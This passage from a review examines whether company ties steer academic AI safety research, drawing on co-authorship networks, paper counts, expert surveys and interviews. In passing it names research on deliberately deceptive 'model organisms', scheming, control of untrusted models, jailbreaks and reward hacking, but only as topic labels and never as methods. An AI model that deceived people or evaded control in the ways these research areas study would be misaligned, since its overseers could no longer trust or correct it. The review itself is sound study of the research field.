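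The network is good evidence that these exchanges happen, but much weaker evidence that everyone keeps their autonomy, because bylines don't show who could have turned a project down. It also misses informal ties. Transformer reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the leading companies, and these people may influence each other's choice of problems without writing a paper together.

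### Objections to the sample

Thieser and LaViolette asked readers to check their data, and several objected that the sample was too small. One commenter estimated that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another suggested being less selective about quality and about what counts as safety, then seeing whether the results changed. A commenter called josh l objected that the sample reflected what a few experts consider important, and noted that about 5,000 papers had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the sample.

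The students agreed that a larger sample would be a useful check and said they planned to try one. They had considered choosing papers by fixed criteria, but worried that keywords would misrepresent a fragmented field whose members come from many disciplines. Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which other experts they should include.

josh l had also suggested mapping citations. Thieser answered that citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship, since researchers cite work for many reasons and older papers have had longer to collect them. The students were studying collaboration, not influence. This is a reasonable choice for their purposes, but it limits how much the network can contribute to the question of whether companies change what academics study.

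They also want to build a comparison network for another field with strong industry ties. Without one, it is hard to know whether people who move between institutions are more important in AI safety than in the rest of computer science.

### How one fellow can change the picture

The commenter who mentioned MATS also questioned the central position of universities. Fellowship programmes borrow mentors from companies and universities, and this could affect which institutions appear on the papers. Thieser and LaViolette agreed this was a potential problem and added that fellows might list the university where they are studying. Work done in or near a company would then count as university work.

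Suppose four Anthropic employees write a paper with a fellow, a Berkeley doctoral student who did all the work during a placement at Anthropic. If the student lists Berkeley as their affiliation, the paper adds a link between Anthropic and Berkeley with a weight of ln 5, or about 1.6. If the student lists Anthropic, the paper adds no link because all five authors belong to the same institution.

One person's affiliation can therefore create a link about half as strong as the link from a paper with five authors on each side. It also gives Berkeley credit for another paper, even if nobody else there knew about the project. If many fellows list their affiliations this way, universities will look more central and companies less insular than they are.

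Neither way of recording the fellow is clearly correct. Anthropic's fellows are not employees, and a student may have brought an idea or method from the university. Recording both institutions would preserve more information but would still link Berkeley to Anthropic. It would be better to treat the fellowship as a separate affiliation and calculate the results with and without it. The students said they would check how common the problem is and look for a way to show which authors are mentors or fellows.

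The data can also miss a real connection with a university when a visiting student lists only the company. Among 200 papers, a few dozen such cases could noticeably change the rankings, particularly for universities with only a handful of papers.

### The separation between safety and ethics

In a much larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at how researchers divide by subject. They used lists of safety and ethics keywords, then a language model, to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords and 9 per cent both.

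They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Their figures for each side imply that chance alone would give about 51 per cent, so the separation is real but smaller than 83 per cent may suggest. It would be an assortativity of about 0.66 on Newman's scale.

That calculation works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, but 51 per cent of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out or to have assigned each to a side. If they left them out, the 83 per cent covers only the more specialised half of the field.

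They also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors could connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6 per cent | 40.0 per cent |
| Both in ethics | 15.0 per cent | 29.5 per cent |
| One in each | 16.9 per cent | 33.8 per cent |

If researchers were labelled "safety" or "ethics" at random, about 21.5 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each field would be connected within five steps. The actual share was lower, but two ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Part of the gap therefore comes from ethics researchers working in smaller, more scattered groups.

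Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But the figure was 86 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Most networks with a few very prolific authors would probably show something similar.

### What the separation means for deployment harm research

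The keyword lists don't separate product defences from long-run alignment work. The safety list contains "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "guardrails", but also "shutdown problem" and "power-seeking". Bias, misinformation and content moderation are on the ethics list, so most research on deployment harms would count as ethics. Neither list includes dependence on chatbots, and a psychologist studying it might publish in a journal the study didn't cover.

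If company researchers mostly write with safety researchers, academics who study deployment harms have fewer co-authors who could introduce them to a mentor or help them get usage data. Students may also hear less about deployment harms if their advisers work on safety. This separation could keep research on deployment harms small even if no company discouraged it. It could also protect that research, since people with few company co-authors have less reason to worry about offending those co-authors.

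Roytburg and Miller did not record which authors worked for companies, so their results don't show whether industry ties caused any of this. They suggest other reasons for the split. Some ethics researchers think speculation about catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Some engineers think ethics researchers call for things like justice without saying what to change in a model. Companies' product teams might well share the engineers' complaint.

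Roytburg and Miller have released their data, so other researchers could add each author's employers, internships and fellowships. They could then check whether company ties are more common on the safety side, and whether academics who start writing with company staff later publish less about bias or misinformation. The 2,328 authors who matched both lists would be the best to follow, because they have shown an interest in both subjects and could plausibly shift their work toward either one.

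## What company and university safety papers study

If industry ties lead academics to study product defences, university papers should come to resemble company papers. Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

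The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", then had a language model check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. A language model also sorted each paper into one of eight topics.

Most of the study's figures use fractional counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. If the other two work at a university outside the six studied, the other half isn't counted. By this method, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies produced 1,527.

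The company papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, compared with 78,858 for the university papers, an average of 22. Google DeepMind's papers had 69,453, more than those of the four most-cited universities combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

A single paper can change these totals a lot. The data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for generative AI from 17,709 to roughly 30,700. Citations also measure which papers other researchers noticed rather than what anyone chose to study. Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than every university.

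The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and both topics grew quickly. The universities' papers focused much more on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what companies research. But their eight topics don't separate product defences from long-run alignment work. "Alignment" includes both making a chatbot helpful and studying whether models seek power, and many jailbreak papers would probably fall under "privacy and security".

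### Research on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to eight sensitive areas. They found 217 university papers (6 per cent of the university total) and 67 company papers (4 per cent of the company total). Dividing their count for each area by the group's total shows which areas account for the difference.

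| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
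| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine and finance account for most of the gap, but Strauss and colleagues classed only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers as safety research. The others could be about software that summarises hospital notes or predicts share prices. Some of these universities have medical schools, so they would be expected to publish more on medicine. Without these two areas, the shares are 3.7 per cent for universities and 3.4 per cent for companies.

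Despite that near-equality, universities gave misinformation almost three times the share of their work that companies did. Companies gave twice the share to accuracy, which covers coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). We would expect this pattern if commercial interest guided the companies' choices, because customers notice wrong answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. But only eight company papers studied misinformation, so a few more could have changed the result.

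Companies and universities studied effects on behaviour, such as persuasion, flattery and addictiveness, to almost the same extent. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies have an obvious motive to avoid this subject, but the academics avoided it too, although they had no product to protect.

Applying the safety percentage for each area to its number of papers gives about 114 safety papers on high-risk uses, or 16 per cent of the two groups' safety research. This share is small, but four times as large as the project's own summary suggests. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) states that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release, but the remaining 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not of their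 safety papers.

### What a small gap could mean

The small difference between the groups is weak evidence for or against company influence. The six universities have many industry ties, so they are a poor stand-in for academics without any. The two groups would look alike if companies had already drawn these academics towards their own agenda, or if companies had no influence and everyone found the same problems interesting.

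Companies and universities may also neglect the same subjects for different reasons. Academics lack usage records, while companies may not want to publish findings from theirs. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in spring 2025, users complained that it had started agreeing with everything they said. In its review, quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI said it had research under way on "mirroring and emotional reliance" but had not made it part of the release process. A count of publications could miss research like this.

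Academic and company research on testing also looked similar. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the testing papers, and found that only about 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with what happens after release. They call the split between work before and after release "roughly even" for academic and company research. They probably mean that the proportions were similar in both groups, since a half-and-half split would contradict the lower percentages. The models left many papers unclassified, and one model put most of these in the "before release" group only when told to choose. This evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that academics spent more of their effort on released products than companies did.

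Safety also made up a larger share of companies' published work, 16 per cent against 12 per cent for universities. Companies keep much of their research on improving models secret, and safety would be a smaller share if they published all of it. The higher share is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't neglect safety as a whole.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the lack of research on released products to commercial incentives and to concern about human extinction. Alignment and testing both grew partly out of this concern. People who hold it see the model itself as the danger, so they focus on its abilities before release. Strauss and colleagues think the concern reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Companies and academics could therefore have drawn the same priorities from it, even if neither had influenced the other.

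### Problems with the measurement

The keyword lists miss relevant papers and pick up irrelevant ones. The medical list contains "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about patients asking a chatbot for advice. The behaviour list contains "addictive" but not "dependence", "loneliness" or "companion". It also contains "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task. Researchers mostly study reward hacking in the laboratory.

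Strauss and colleagues' sorting of papers by topic is hard to check. They name different OpenAI models as the classifier in different parts of their paper, and they don't report how often human readers agreed with the results.

They also give each author only one affiliation. Sizhe Chen, one of six authors on *SecAlign*, listed both Berkeley and Meta, and the rule doesn't make clear which to count. Berkeley has one other author on the paper, so it could be credited with a sixth of the paper or a third. Either way, the paper's most direct link between the two institutions goes unrecorded, which is a serious drawback for anyone studying the effects of industry ties.

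Strauss and colleagues count research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as papers, but not posts by university laboratories or on Meta's website. Where a company posts its work can greatly affect such counts. In Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, the share of safety research among Anthropic's posts appeared to fall steadily, but a commenter pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carried the subliminal learning study and many other safety posts.

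The sample is also entirely American. *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, covers many more countries and uses a very broad definition of safety. It lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States (21 per cent of the total) and 6,772 with an author in China (12 per cent). The Chinese count grew by 365 per cent over the period and the American count by 66 per cent. Tsinghua University in Beijing published 588 articles, more than any other university except Carnegie Mellon.

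These shares are rough. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and some of the articles it includes have no information about the authors' countries. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the American share at 30 per cent for 2018 to 2023. The share fell to 21 per cent when the period moved by one year, probably more because of changes in the data than changes in research.

ETO doesn't break the national figures down by topic. If it did, researchers could see whether academics outside the United States, who presumably intern less often at Anthropic or OpenAI, study the same problems. China would not be a clean comparison, because Tencent and Alibaba also publish safety research and could have similar ties to Chinese universities.

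### A 2024 forecast of what companies would neglect

A few months before Strauss and colleagues' data end, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict the safety research that companies would leave to others, so that governments and charities could avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches.

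Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 were about tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies. The other 11 covered power-seeking, honesty, unlearning, safety by design and model organisms. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, to study it. The team found no papers on control or on multi-agent safety, which concerns accidents that arise when AI systems interact.

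Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback did well by all three standards. Researchers had developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at answering questions. More speculative ways of improving feedback, such as having two models debate while a person judges, had no immediate benefit of this kind. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready to use, which largely means product defences.

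They predicted that companies would have little reason to take up three of the neglected approaches:

- **Model organisms:** a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If a company's research had shown that its products might be unsafe, a court might also be more likely to find it negligent after an accident.
- **Multi-agent safety:** when systems from two companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.
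- **Safety by design:** this means finding new kinds of AI that are safe by construction, perhaps with mathematical proofs. It would take years and could mean abandoning the methods that current products use.

The forecast came with two caveats. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and might keep studying them even though this appeared to go against the company's interests. Google DeepMind already did some multi-agent work, but the search had missed it because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

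The reservation about Anthropic proved correct. Anthropic later made model organisms one of its fellowship's research areas and released an open-source copy of one for other researchers. Delaney and colleagues had considered incentives that would apply to any AI company and had deliberately left out the values of staff and managers. A demonstration of a deceptive model fits Anthropic's public warnings and may help its reputation. Its staff may also think the work is important. In either case, a company's choice of research depends on more than usefulness to a product.

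Delaney and colleagues expected more research on control if outsiders showed it was promising. Anthropic's alignment researchers included control in the list of problems they recommended in January 2025. The main new funding for safety by design that Delaney and colleagues mention came from the British government, whose Advanced Research and Invention Agency was putting £59 million into AI with formal guarantees of safety. This fits their view that companies would leave the subject to others, though one programme can't establish it.

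### Topic counts to 2026

Two more recent counts cover far more papers but don't separate companies from universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) uses a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a similar method for ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics between 2020 and 2025. The table gives the number of papers on some of the main topics in each count. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and safeguards are protections such as filters.

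| Topic | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
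| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

About half of the papers in each count are on alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, the topics most likely to help protect a current product. About 3 per cent are on scheming, control, model organisms or agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave), which are the clearest examples of long-run alignment work. The division is crude, because interpretability can serve either purpose, scalable oversight is mostly about future models, and some papers on alignment training will be too. Even so, the papers at these conferences lean heavily towards methods that developers could use soon.

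The counts include only conference papers. Researchers often publish work on model organisms or control as preprints or blog posts, as Anthropic does, so the count of five papers on model organisms in eight years understates how much research there is on them.

The balance of topics changed as the field grew. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while the groups of topics that include attacks, defences, alignment training and tests of models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations fell from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent, although the number of papers on it rose from about six to about eight, as the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Its share seems to have fallen because most researchers who arrived later chose other topics, not because large numbers of theorists switched to subjects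 such as jailbreaks.

If companies have influenced the field, they may have done so mainly through newcomers. A study that followed only people who already worked on safety in 2020 would miss that influence.

Silva also recorded what evidence papers used. About 1 per cent of safety papers studied people and 0.8 per cent drew on systems already in use, compared with 10.5 and 4.8 per cent of ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because Silva generally classed research on discrimination and similar harms as ethics. The choice of definition can change the results greatly. Silva re-examined 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and counted only 27 per cent of them as safety. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning.

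### Concern about catastrophe

Long before chatbots were commercial products, some researchers worried that a very capable AI might escape human control. Roytburg and Miller trace the agenda of safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider preventing human extinction a moral priority. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these worries into technical problems that machine learning researchers could study.

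*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. The safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what models can do, while the ethics papers dealt with injustice and harms people had already suffered. About 95 per cent of all the papers did not engage with the other field's concerns. The study itself has an industry tie, since Kasirzadeh holds posts at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon.

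A researcher trained in the safety tradition might ignore dependence on chatbots without trying to please a company. That would fit the similar gaps in Anthropic's fellowship and the Alignment Project. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew part of their collection of safety papers from the websites of 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, so it probably reflects what those laboratories and researchers considered important.

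The conference counts fit this explanation less well. If most researchers chose their topics out of fear of catastrophe, there should be many papers on deceptive models, control and biological weapons. Silva found only 28 papers on scheming, control, biological risk and tests for dangerous abilities, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Some researchers may study interpretability or jailbreaks because they fear catastrophe, and they might not mention this in their abstracts. But concern about catastrophe seems to explain what is missing from safety research better than it explains the large number of jailbreak papers.

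### Philanthropy

Charitable funders who share this concern could also have set the agenda. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* includes a search of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most common philanthropic funder, appeared in ten.

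Open Philanthropy was linked to far more papers than any other charity, but its 120 papers were only about 5 per cent of the total. The search linked about 600 papers to at least one organisation or funder on its list. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search probably missed some links, but not enough to change the trend. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the established safety organisations.

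In the same figures, Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so these three companies were directly involved in at most about a tenth of the total. The search didn't cover past internships or every other technology company, so the full share with an industry tie must be higher. But many of these researchers probably took up safety without a grant from a charity or a co-author at a leading AI company.

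### Academic fashion

Fashion explains the timing best. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous and the 2023 suffix attack gave researchers a method to copy. A student could see that jailbreak papers were getting accepted and write another one without doing an internship.

Fashion and company influence can still overlap. Companies decided which models to release and what their chatbots should refuse, and they wrote many of the papers that newcomers read first. Strauss and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent. A new student who looks for a problem in the best-known recent papers will therefore often find one that a company chose, without having met anyone there.

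## What researchers say about industry influence

Counts of papers show what academics published, but not why. Surveys and interviews can reveal more about the reasons, but most cover language research or AI in general, and their questions are more often about the respondents' field than about their own work.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether they agreed with 32 contested statements. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. The first statement was "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, but had no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 74 per cent agreed. The figure was 82 per cent among academics and 58 per cent among people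 in industry.

The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. Of these, 73 per cent were academics and 22 per cent worked in industry. Americans were overrepresented, at 58 per cent of respondents compared with 35 per cent of ACL members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

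Respondents also guessed how many of the others would agree, by choosing one of five ranges. Their average guess was more than 15 percentage points too low. Part of this gap comes from the team scoring each range as its midpoint, so that someone who correctly chose "60 to 80 per cent" counted as guessing 70. Michael and colleagues suggest that the large number of academics in the sample may also have pushed agreement above what people expected. But this can't explain much of the gap, since even a sample split equally between academia and industry would have produced about 70 per cent agreement. Researchers do seem to have underestimated how many colleagues shared their concern.

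This kind of mistake could affect which problems researchers choose to study. Junior researchers may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers not to value it. A student who wanted to study the harms of a company's product might drop the idea, wrongly believing that most of the field was happy to follow the companies' lead. The survey didn't test whether this happens.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "too much influence". They could have been thinking of hiring, control of the best models or the choice of research topics. Some may have been unhappy with the field in general, since 67 per cent also agreed that most of its published research was of "dubious scientific value". 82 per cent expected industry to produce most of the next decade's most-cited papers, so many evidently didn't see citations as a sign that companies were leading the field in a good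 direction.

### The AAAI panel

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 survey, so its figures describe opinion before chatbots became a mass product. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a broader survey for a panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67 per cent from academics and 19 per cent from corporate researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM chaired the panel, and three of its 24 members listed posts at Microsoft or Sony.

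In its chapter on ethics and safety, the panel asks whether partnerships with companies could give academics the computing power they lack, or would create too large a conflict of interest. It leaves the question open and reports no survey answers on it there. Respondents most often named misinformation (75 per cent), privacy (59 per cent) and responsibility (49 per cent) as the most pressing ethical challenges. Only about 160 people appear to have answered this part, judging by the percentages.

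Misinformation is a deployment harm, but very few of the university papers that Strauss and colleagues examined were about it. Academics may therefore be working on problems other than the ones they worry about. Company influence may be the reason, or computer scientists may consider misinformation a job for psychologists or political scientists. 85.5 per cent of respondents did want people from several disciplines to work on AI safety. One respondent complained that their students graduated and did "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

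### How safety specialists rank research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which safety research deserved more money. They invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who responded rated the areas they knew from a list of 105. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that produced the 2024 forecast of what companies would neglect.

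Respondents gave each area two marks from 1 to 5. The first was for importance, meaning whether solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. The second was for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. The team then multiplied the averages:

Promise = mean importance × mean tractability

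The highest possible score is 25. Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to be ranked, including these:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
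| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 22 | Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| 59 | Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |

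The specialists mostly preferred practical tests of what models can do. They ranked control and model organisms, which hardly appear at the main conferences, well above the much more popular subject of jailbreak defences. They did not reject product defences as a whole, because a company could use better monitoring of agents straight away. They ranked the theory of agents, which is long-run alignment work, below jailbreak defences.

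This is what we would expect if something other than importance drew academics to jailbreaks, such as company interest or the ease of getting a paper published. But the evidence is very thin because only four people rated jailbreak defences. If one of them had scored the area one point higher on both importance and tractability, it would have risen from 51st to about 37th. A crowded subject may also score low on tractability because another $10 million would add little to the money already spent on it.

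However, the team recruited mainly by inviting people who had written key papers in each area, and they may overrate their own subject. If they do, a middling score for jailbreak defences is more informative than a high score for tests of dangerous abilities.

The survey provides almost no information about deployment harms. All 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy received too few ratings to be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be because so many respondents were machine learning academics, who could have favoured topics popular in their field. The team also left research on social factors off the list, so a study of how chatbots affect users' friendships would have had no obvious place on it.

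Of the 43 respondents who described their jobs, about half were academics and over a quarter were industry researchers. The team did not ask about company grants or past internships, so it is impossible to tell whether academics with industry ties ranked product defences higher than other academics did. Even with that information, the groups would probably have been too small to compare.

In a written comment, one person worried that research on predicting new abilities could also help companies build more dangerous models, and wanted funders to help independent and academic researchers work with the most advanced systems. Of the 31 people who favoured research areas concerned with dangerous abilities, five said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for skilled staff. Academics who share that view have a reason to accept company support even if they would prefer another source.

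### How researchers describe choosing a problem

For the master's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Sam Work interviewed 12 researchers at universities and companies in Britain, Canada and the United States. The researchers joined through one another's recommendations and, as Work stresses, do not represent the field.

All 12 researchers were aware of a trade-off between resources and control over their research, but they didn't agree that companies offered less control. One company researcher had felt more pressure at a university because of the constant need to publish papers and complete funding forms. Another was returning to a university because their company had begun to focus on outside clients and its research had become more short-term. Many who had moved into industry said the type of research they did had not fundamentally changed.

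Some researchers said that companies influenced even academics with no industry ties. One academic said reviewers had begun rejecting papers that lacked experiments on Atari video games, a test Google DeepMind had made famous. The academic thought this was a bad reason to reject a paper, but others said that ignoring current fashions could damage a career. A safety researcher might similarly feel obliged to test a defence on the models and attacks that company papers use.

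The interviewees also disagreed about the exchange of students. One company researcher was glad to have three or four interns a year from top universities. Another said universities were becoming "almost like suppliers of grad students for companies" as they competed for funding, and thought this would harm them in the long run. The same person wanted academics to pursue big ideas with no obvious financial motive, though interviewees recognised that such work was hard to fund.

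For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees described a cycle in which an influential paper appears, other researchers quickly apply its method to new tasks, and only later do they look for its flaws or for a different approach. Many regarded these early follow-up papers as easy and low in status, but some had written them at the start of their careers in case their riskier projects failed. The many small variations on known jailbreaks could have a similar explanation.

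Shared software also affected their choices. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one said. Gururaja and colleagues call such software "implicit funding". A free tool lets a research group do a project it could not otherwise afford, but it also makes projects that don't fit the tool relatively more expensive. Language researchers also came to rely heavily on a few models. Of the papers added to the ACL Anthology in 2021, 46.7 per cent cited Google's BERT.

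Safety research has a similar imbalance. Releasing a model makes jailbreaks much easier to study but does little to help research on dependence, even if the company never meant to influence anyone's choice of topic.

Public funders can have a similar effect. Senior interviewees remembered when DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for language research without demanding particular results. One said that after a new director arrived in 2001, the agency wanted measured progress every year. Some regretted the loss of money for risky ideas, while others thought measurement had helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work. A government agency could have taught academics to prefer problems with a clear score long before chatbot companies gave them refusal rates to measure.

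Neither interview study was about safety, and both missed many of the people for whom internships matter most. Everyone in the 2016 study already had a PhD. Gururaja and colleagues required participants to have at least three publications, so they spoke to few junior students, whose interests are probably easier to change.

### What people can report about themselves

The 74 per cent figure is good evidence of concern about industry influence among active language researchers, but it is not an estimate of how many had changed their research because of a company. A researcher who thinks companies have too much influence on the field may never have changed a topic because of one, while someone content with industry's role might have picked a thesis topic because a mentor at Meta suggested it.

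People may not notice influence on themselves, either. One company researcher told Sam Work that they couldn't tell whether academics chose the same problem after reading company papers or had learned to think in a similar way. The interviewees who said their research hadn't changed after they moved to industry may well be right, but industrial selection would produce the same answer.

Asking researchers directly can still be useful. The dissertation describes a survey from around 1990, in which about 700 neural network researchers gave their reasons for choosing the subject. Those who had entered during a boom were more likely to mention recent successes, available funding, financial rewards and a lack of other topics, while those who had started earlier were more likely to mention the intellectual appeal. A survey of safety researchers could make the same comparison between people who entered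 the field before and after ChatGPT.

Who answers a survey can bias its results in either direction. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed 155 researchers about paid online workers who use language models to do their tasks, suggests that people who saw this as a problem were more likely to respond. Critics of industry may also have been more likely to answer the 2022 survey, although they had less reason to single it out because it covered many other subjects. But that survey excluded anyone who had stopped publishing. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees knew linguists who had left language research because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning. If company priorities drive people out of safety research in the same way, a survey of those who remain will miss them.

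None of the surveys described here asked safety students whether an internship or fellowship had changed their topic. Asking former fellows now would help, but some will have forgotten their earlier plans, and those who want a job at the company may be reluctant to say that it influenced their choice of topic. A better survey would ask applicants, before they see any mentor's projects, what they would study without a placement, and ask them again a year after the placement ends.
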